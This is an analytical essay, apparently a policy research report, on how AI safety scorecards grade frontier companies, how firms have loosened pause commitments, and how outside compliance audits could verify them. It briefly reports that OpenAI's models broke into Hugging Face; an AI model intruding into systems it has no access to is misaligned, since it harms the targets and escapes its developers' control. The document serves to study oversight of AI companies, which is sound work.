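The review may well have improved the scores, since a reviewer can catch a missed passage or notice that two companies got different marks for the same wording. But it yields no reliability figure, because no two people scored the same framework independently. A reviewer who reads a score of 25% with a paragraph of reasons might accept it, even if they would have given 50% when scoring from scratch. The process was also meant to reduce disagreement, so minimal disagreement at the end is little evidence of how far apart the researchers' independent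 scores would have been.

Splitting the work between two first graders also makes it harder to compare scores across parts of the rating. Governance has the highest "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best practice of its rivals on every criterion, at 75% against 28% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI is still being developed. That is plausible, but a more generous first grader would also raise the governance scores. The reviewers checked for consistency between companies, which would not necessarily reveal that one part was graded more generously than another.

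Reviewers for the AI Safety Index separately grade the same company and domain, but the Future of Life Institute keeps those grades confidential and publishes only the averages. An average of C could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. Readers also don't know how many of the seven reviewers graded each domain.

Letter grades also need a different statistic. Ordinary kappa treats a B against a C as the same size of disagreement as an A against an F, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls wrong for graded scales. A weighted kappa penalizes large gaps more than small ones, but the result can depend heavily on the weights chosen. In *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI systems while they run, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74 depending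 on the weighting, and agreement on one more mechanism would have raised the highest of these to 0.87. The Index covers nine companies, so kappa for any single domain would be almost as sensitive to the weighting and to a single grade.

The Institute averages the Index reviewers' scores, which cancels much of the noise if their differences are random. But if reviewers differ on principle, the average depends on who was invited. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes this kind of principled disagreement among three experts who assessed the safety of AI in mental health. They agreed poorly on every factor, and worst on the high-stakes items, and their differences followed from their clinical schools of thought. On the factor with the least agreement, the reliability of a single expert was 0.09, where 1 is perfect, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.22.

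That was a different task, and the Index reviewers may agree far better. But they have different backgrounds and are free to choose weights, so some disagreement on principle seems likely. The Institute could show how far they agree by publishing the spread of grades in each domain without names. With only a few reviewers per domain, readers might guess who gave which grade, which is a real drawback if confidentiality makes reviewers franker. SaferAI doesn't have this problem. It publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, and a second team could grade the same frameworks without looking at the first team's answers.

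### Comparing the scorecards

Even if graders within a rating can't be compared, the ratings can be compared with each other. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both cover the same five companies. The December 2025 scores are from the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and the ranks count only these five companies.

| Company | SaferAI | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
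|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.10 (5th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. For n companies, you take the difference d between each company's two ranks, square the differences, add them up and calculate:

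ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Against the December edition, Meta's ranks differ by two places and Google DeepMind's and xAI's by one each, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With five companies, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Against the July edition, only Meta's and Google DeepMind's ranks differ, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

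These correlations are high, but five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways. Fourteen of those rankings correlate with SaferAI's at 0.7 or higher, so a random ranking would do so about one time in nine. Five reach 0.9 or higher, a chance of one in 24.

A correlation based on five companies can also change sharply because of a tiny difference in scores. In December, Meta was 0.07 points behind xAI. Had it been just ahead, the correlation would have been 0.9 in both editions, so the apparent growth in agreement depends on that 0.07-point gap. If anything, the dates suggest that agreement should have fallen, because SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which was still in force when the Institute collected evidence for its December edition but had been replaced by July.

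The table does support the weaker conclusion that neither rating places xAI's safety policy above Anthropic's, but most people would have expected that. The two ratings disagree about the companies in the middle, which are harder to compare.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, and so does AI Lab Watch.

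Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in what each scorecard grades. SaferAI scores only the text of safety frameworks, while the other two also consider material such as research and model cards. On the text alone, Meta has some advantages. It describes how each catastrophe it worries about might happen, including concrete threat scenarios, and it makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary language such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

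The four parts of the rating, which count equally, show how thin the lead is:

| Part of the rating | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 15% | 11% |
| Overall | 21% | 20% |

Google DeepMind is ahead on treating risks, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring. If that part counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three sharing the rest equally, the two companies would have the same score. Different graders could also have closed the gap. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. There are 65 criteria, so raising a company from 25% to 50% on three criteria of average weight would add just over a point to its total.

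The two scores are better read as a tie. The remaining disagreement is about whether Google DeepMind is roughly equal to Meta or clearly ahead of it.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced similar disagreement for decades among the agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) studied six of these agencies. Across the 924 companies that all six had rated, the correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at 0.99.

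Berg and colleagues distinguish three reasons why ratings diverge. Scope divergence means raters cover different subjects, as when the AI Safety Index grades military use and SaferAI doesn't. Measurement divergence means raters assess the same subject differently. On outside testing, for example, the White House study gave Nvidia its point for taking part in one public event, while the AI Safety Index looks for independent experts with meaningful access to a model before release. Weight divergence means raters disagree about how much a subject should count.

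Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how much weight each agency put on every category, and calculated how much of the disagreement came from each source. Measurement accounted for 56%, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Nobody has done this for AI scorecards, and the five companies they share are too few to do it well, so the percentages for AI may be quite different. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that raters who cover the same subjects and agree on the weights will agree on the scores.

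Stelling and colleagues explain the case of Meta and Google DeepMind by a difference in scope. The AI Safety Index offers a way to test this, because one of its six domains covers only safety frameworks and uses the four parts of SaferAI's rating as its indicators. If scope were the whole explanation, the two companies should get the same grade in that domain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+, a full grade lower. In July 2026, the gap was smaller, with a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta.

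So scope can't explain the whole gap. Weights could explain some of it, because a reviewer who cared mostly about treating risks would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta even on SaferAI's own numbers. But Google DeepMind's lead on treating risks is only seven points out of 100, which hardly amounts to a full letter grade. Changes to the documents don't explain much either, at least in December, when SaferAI and the Institute were judging frameworks from roughly the same period. That leaves measurement, meaning that the reviewers thought better of Google DeepMind's text, or worse of Meta's, than SaferAI did.

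Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", or halo effect, that could produce such a difference. An agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others too. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they accounted for the company and the category. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read about Google DeepMind's research and watermarking might judge its framework more favorably. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the AI Safety Index, and the grades needed to check are confidential.

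### Shared evidence

The Institute's July 2026 edition drew on SaferAI's indicators and its evidence about each framework, though the Institute's own reviewers did all the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked a passage, the reviewers may have overlooked it too, and both ratings would then be wrong in the same direction. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but because of this shared evidence, the two results are not independent confirmations. Disagreements between the ratings are more informative, because differences in the underlying evidence are less likely to have caused them.

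The same caution applies more widely, because the Index also draws on AI Lab Watch and every scorecard relies on companies' own accounts. A company that describes a test it never ran could receive the same undeserved credit on every scorecard.

An independent second rating would be most useful where a rater has a stake in the result. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework, which then came third of twelve with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help, and the framework may have scored well because advice from risk management specialists made it better. But the AI Safety Index doesn't cover G42, so it can't be used to check that score.

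### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable if different graders would give the same scores, and valid if the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Graders can agree completely and still measure the wrong thing. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing safety information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Two graders would probably agree on that score, but Wang and colleagues did not treat membership as evidence that a company shared any information about risks, and they scored information sharing separately.

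*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a way to score research papers, treats agreement between its coders as "evidence of scorability", not as proof that the scores are valid. By that standard, the kappa of 0.67 for the 2023 Transparency Index shows that its questions have fairly clear answers, but not that those answers together measure transparency.

Raters may have to accept less agreement between graders to get a more valid measure, or the reverse. Graders can easily agree on whether a company names a trust and safety team, but a company can name a team and ignore it. Whether the team has real power is closer to what matters, but graders working from public documents would often disagree about it. The Transparency Index leans towards the first kind of question. The AI Safety Index leans towards the second by letting experts use their judgment, and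 it may be the more valid rating of safety even if its reviewers disagree a good deal.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining a clear threshold for dangerous abilities even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

If everyone adopted the same standard, the scorecards would agree, but possibly on the wrong answer. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because that would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. Their objection seems to apply at least as strongly to AI safety, where researchers are still working out what a good safety framework should contain.

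Credit ratings agree so well partly because they all measure the chance that a borrower will default, and defaults can eventually be observed. Berg (2025), in a later summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. AI safety ratings don't have one either. The disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a company that has avoided them may be careful or just lucky.

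Smaller incidents are more common, but they are a poor test of the ratings. OpenAI came second in both SaferAI's rating and the July 2026 Index, and that same month it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A single incident doesn't prove the ratings wrong. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison with lower-ranked companies, because even a careless company will avoid such an incident if its models can't carry out the attack.

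## Raising a score without changing practice

Graders work mostly from what companies write, so a company can sometimes improve its rating by changing its documents without changing its conduct. It can add promises that earn points, which raises a score based on the policy's text, or remove promises it might break, which protects a score based on its conduct. Several companies have loosened or removed promises, though it is hard to show that they did so to help their scores. There is much less evidence that companies add promises just to earn points.

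### Writing for the graders

SaferAI publishes its 65 criteria, their weights, and suggestions for improving every score it gave. A company could score 51%, against a median of 18%, by copying the best passage on each criterion from its rivals' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues present the 51% as a sign that better frameworks are feasible, but a company could also reach it by changing only the text of its framework, without running any new tests.

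Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. This could explain why, on 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they treat as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, or, as Stelling and colleagues also suggest, these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Nobody has shown that a company made a promise to gain points and never meant to keep it, so this is still only a prediction.

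Companies answer surveys selectively. Anthropic and Meta, for example, left blank the Future of Life Institute's question about paying outside testers. A company may skip a question to hide an awkward answer or only because the details are confidential, and there is no evidence that skipping a question has raised a grade.

A company can raise its score by answering the Index's survey, because engagement with the survey is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Suppose a reviewer weights the ten equally and gives an A for answering and an F for not answering. The indicator then makes up a sixtieth of the total, so answering adds 4/60, or about 0.07 points. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer. On these assumptions, the survey alone would explain their order.

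Rewarding answers makes sense because they put new information on the record. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the rise in participation "shows that they care", but companies may be participating only to improve their grades.

### Promises that are harder to break

A company that replaces "will" with "may" in its policy usually loses points when graders score the text, but it also gives those grading its conduct less to check. Stelling and colleagues followed two such revisions in 2025. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed its promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework with a reference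 to an "appropriate governance function".

SaferAI lowered both companies' scores, so the weaker wording is well documented. Whether their practice changed is unknown, because a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process, or the reverse.

Some companies make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets the company justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. To show that a company broke a rule like this, an outsider would need to know about its competitors' models as well as the company's own. The standard also drops whenever a competitor lowers its own, and some researchers fear that companies could weaken their safeguards together. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed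 out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Companies have also changed commitments shortly before or after they would have applied. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

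Anthropic amended its stricter security standard on May 14, 2025, when none of its models had to meet it. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the standard later that month. It argued that at this level the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal the model. That may be right, but the dates don't show whether Anthropic held this view before it faced the deadline.

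In another case, Anthropic changed a testing rule after missing its deadline. On its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The same tests would have been on time under the new rule. OpenAI got a similar result without changing any text. On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it explained what its cybersecurity rule had meant.

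The timing in these cases is documented, but it is at most an allegation that the companies acted to avoid being caught in a breach.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most disputed revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the earlier policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

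The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), said that if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the required security was in place.

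Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

In the 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whether the company has to delay depends on its competitors:

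| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | The same | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |
| A close competitor lacks strong safety measures | The same, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No commitment to delay |

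The new commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. They require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. The last row probably matters most, since several developers are competing closely and some have no safety framework.

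Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for restructuring its policy. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed its thresholds, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's spirit, and it chose instead to restructure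 the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* objected that if the old policy had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

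The commenter is right about the size of the change, although the footnote shows that the old policy was not quite unconditional. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause unless it invoked an exception that carried public obligations, whereas version 3.0 allows it to continue unless one of two narrow situations applies.

The revision doesn't seem to have saved Anthropic from an imminent pause. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required a security standard that Anthropic had already activated and a written case about the risks of misaligned models. But the next threshold for AI research required protection against theft by states.

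### How the revision moves the two scores

Suppose that Anthropic trains a model that needs protection against state hackers and can't yet provide it. A competitor has a similar model with weak safeguards, so Anthropic keeps training without invoking the old exception. A rater scores both the pause commitment and Anthropic's adherence to it (the figures are invented):

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
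|---|---|---|
| Text score | 75 | 25 |
| Conduct score | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 37.5 | 62.5 |

Weakening the promise lowers the text score but raises the conduct score, because Anthropic no longer breaks the promise. The average rises by 25 points even though the model, its security and the decision have not changed. A rater could prevent this by judging conduct against a fixed outside standard, or by continuing to report whether the company meets the promise it dropped.

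So far, published ratings don't show the expected fall in the text score. SaferAI has scored only version 2.2, and the Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic's grade for its framework after the revision. Version 3.0 added material that a grader might reward. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, get outside review of some of these reports, and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

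Anthropic has since done more than its written policy required. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company said it had pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Both Nolan and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) note that the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

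Reports differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A grader would need to know what the pause covered, because a company that only delays a release can keep training the model and using it internally.

Chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive, and Nolan mentions no rule that required it. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has made no commitment to delay. Delaying and going ahead would both have been consistent with that sentence, so a rater who only checks whether Anthropic kept its promises would give it no credit for the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay on the decision, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing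 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous levels. Some of the four made their pledges depend on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". In its main recommendations, the Institute tells Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but for OpenAI and Meta it focuses on measurable thresholds and oversight.

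Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed having the option of a wider pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The Institute objects that these statements apply only if many companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under terms they can verify.

### Honest learning and what a change log should show

A company that never revised its policy would keep the mistakes in its first version. Early thresholds may measure the wrong ability, and a strict deadline can produce worse tests, as Anthropic said of its three-month interval. Stelling and colleagues accept that a policy may look weaker because the company has learned from such problems. But they object that without a change log and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't tell whether xAI and Google DeepMind learned something or retreated from their commitments. They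 contrast both companies with Anthropic, which explained version 3.0 of its policy at length.

A company can give a good reason for a change it made for convenience, so a useful change log would include more than reasons. It would show the old and new wording side by side and state what the company may now do that it couldn't do before. It would also identify any model close to triggering the old rule and date the evidence that prompted the change. If that evidence came from tests or research well before the rule was due to apply, the company more likely changed the rule because of what it had learned than for convenience.

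Anthropic's records meet this standard unevenly. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a change log. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which doesn't mention pausing. Anthropic's page of versions has marked-up comparisons for four of the smaller updates, but not for this one. The new policy's introduction does state that Anthropic no longer commits to reducing its own risks regardless of what others do, and both versions are online to compare.

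Later entries can be just as hard to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic doesn't say in the entry whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, so readers have to work that out from the marked-up text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this revision in a section on policy changes since the previous report.

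Anthropic keeps a better record of its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each past goal, with its date, deadline and outcome. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on October 6. Readers can see that Anthropic didn't weaken the goal, but they have to trust its judgment that it succeeded.

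Whether revisions loosen or tighten a policy is also evidence, because a company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose. In April 2026, Anthropic made its policy stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports and to request reviews. This change was much smaller than the one to the pause commitment.

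### Graders with a stake in the result

SaferAI helped write the G42 framework that it then ranked third, as it disclosed. It drew its criteria from a risk management framework that three of the study's authors had helped write. Everyone who reviewed the scores was also an author of the study.

This could have raised G42's score without any favoritism. Advisers who believe in annual outside audits will recommend them to a client, and as graders they will give the client credit for promising them. G42 got 90% for its promise of outside audits, the highest score on that criterion. Leaving G42 out changes the overall results only slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI are still first and second, the median is still 18%, and Meta moves up to third.

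The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a milder case. One of its authors joined Google, which the index scores, but only after scoring had ended. People often discuss a job before they take it, so it would help to know when the author's talks with Google began. The index also leaves less room for favoritism than a reviewer's overall letter grade, because it relies on yes-or-no questions and published evidence.

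The Future of Life Institute's indicators give it a conflict of interest. They count whether a company took part in the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the Institute organized. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A company could reject such a ban and still test its models carefully, so the endorsement indicator partly measures agreement with the Institute's campaign. If the indicators are weighted equally, endorsement could be worth 0.07 points, the same as the survey.

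The Institute lists both indicators by name, but because its reviewers grade confidentially, readers can't recalculate the results with those two left out. Axios noted that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This doesn't make their grades wrong, since experts who have studied a risk closely may well be worried about it. But the low grades would be harder to dismiss if the panel also included people less worried about these risks.

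### Mistral's reply to its grade

Companies rarely reply to their grades in public. Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 Index, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalizes open models like its own. Customers can download Mistral's models, adapt them, and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also said it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

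This objection is reasonable for some indicators. For example, a company that releases its weights is at an obvious disadvantage on the indicator for how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul or why it didn't answer the survey. Meta published a framework while releasing models anyone could download.

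## Reviews with access to the company

Raters who rely on public information can't determine whether Larch AI, the fictional company from earlier, gave its outside biologists four weeks with a model or six days. Someone with access to the company could find out in an afternoon by reading the contract and the login records and asking the biologists. In a compliance review, an outside party uses this kind of access to internal records or staff to check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

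A compliance reviewer checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, on the right model, and acted on the results. This differs from testing the model itself, for example to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes compliance from adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep risks low if the company followed it.

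### Choosing the reviewer, the records and the test

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, consulting firms, law firms, security auditors, specialized AI auditors and firms that evaluate AI models. They find that none has every skill needed. The accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance reviews and confidential material but know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the models well but had never done a compliance review. A company could get both kinds of expertise by having an accounting firm hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor.

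The records a reviewer might see fall into four groups:

- **Structural:** organization charts, board minutes and public documents, which show who is supposed to be responsible for what.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, process documents and approval emails, which show whether the promised processes exist.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish.
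- **Technical:** system logs, test results and the models themselves.

The reviewer also has to turn the framework into something measurable. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The reviewer could grade that sentence as pass or fail, which takes little work but leaves room for interpretation. Alternatively, the company could translate the promise into controls, such as naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter, and the reviewer could check a random sample of these controls. A third option is to grade how mature each process is on a five-step scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

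Access doesn't help with discretionary language, such as Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions (cited by Homewood and colleagues).

The paper combines these choices into three versions of a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
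| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Test | The framework's own words | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What customers, industry bodies and governments learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company fails | No delays | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for more key areas |
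| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would add almost nothing to a public score. An accounting firm would read organization charts and board minutes, and the public would learn only that it had done so. But a rater with an indicator for "has an outside compliance review" might give the minimalist version the same point as the comprehensive one. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two versions in their first review. Of those two, only the second would reliably tell outsiders whether the company had complied.

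### Benefits, costs and false assurance

A review can improve compliance as well as measure it. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Published results would also inform competitors. For example, Anthropic's commitments to delay depend partly on evidence about its competitors' safety measures, which reviews of those companies could supply.

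The most serious drawback is the security risk, since a reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights also learns where that protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In their main example, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

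Attackers also target AI evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

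Reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, and some of this work takes a small company as long as it takes a large one.

A reviewer might also fail a company that complied, which would unfairly damage its reputation. Wrongly passing a company seems more likely, because reviewers want to keep large clients, and employees may stay silent out of fear or because their pay depends on the company's success. A mistaken pass could do more harm than a mistaken public score, because readers can look up the evidence behind a public score but have to trust the reviewer about evidence they can't see.

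### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. For instance, strong safeguards on a public chatbot don't show that a stronger model used only by employees is well guarded. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could be hired as auditors, including METR and Apollo Research. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute, AVERI, promotes auditing and plans pilots but isn't trying to become the auditor.

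The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels don't measure safety, so an audit at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

**AAL-1 (limited assurance)** covers one AI system over a few weeks or months. Auditors test several versions of the model, with some safeguards switched off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. They could still find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious conflict between a policy and the company's internal documents. For example, an AAL-1 auditor could read the additional evaluations that Google says it ran on Deep Think but hasn't published.

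**AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** takes months at least, and the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, and records of the company's computing use, decisions and past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This can reveal negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample.

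Answering many of the questions that public ratings leave open takes about this much access. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could look for documents from before the release that show how OpenAI understood its own rule, and read how its Safety Advisory Group ruled out long-range autonomy. In the White House study, ten companies got no points for protecting model weights, and an AAL-2 audit would probably show whether they had poor security or just hadn't described it.

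An **AAL-3 (high assurance)** review lasts for years. Auditors have full access to every model, monitor the company continuously, and can examine any system or decision. They track computing power closely enough to notice a major undisclosed training run. They could therefore confirm that a company had halted development as promised, or that OpenAI hadn't relaxed its safeguards without announcing it. They might still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring.

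At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors would assume that the company may be trying to cheat. They would use tamper-evident logs, checks built into the hardware, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, and several teams would work independently. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even these audits could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

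Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these figures as very uncertain. SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that, so cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Feasibility is a bigger problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

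### Auditing a promise to protect model weights

Suppose Larch AI promises that employees can open the weights of an unreleased model only with temporary permission, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. (Anthropic listed similar controls among its security plans in October 2024, though it called the plans non-binding.) Larch's system recorded 2,400 grants of access last year. An auditor working at AAL-2 might proceed like this:

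| What Larch has to show | What the auditor inspects | What the auditor samples or tests |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague approves each grant | The rules in the access system | 60 random grants, each traced to its reason and approval |
| Access is temporary | The expiry settings | When access ended for the same 60 grants |
| There is no other way to reach the weights | A list of every place they are stored, including backups | 60 entries from the storage logs, each traced back to a grant |
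| Someone would notice misuse | The alert rules and past alerts | Whether opening a fake weights file sets off an alert |

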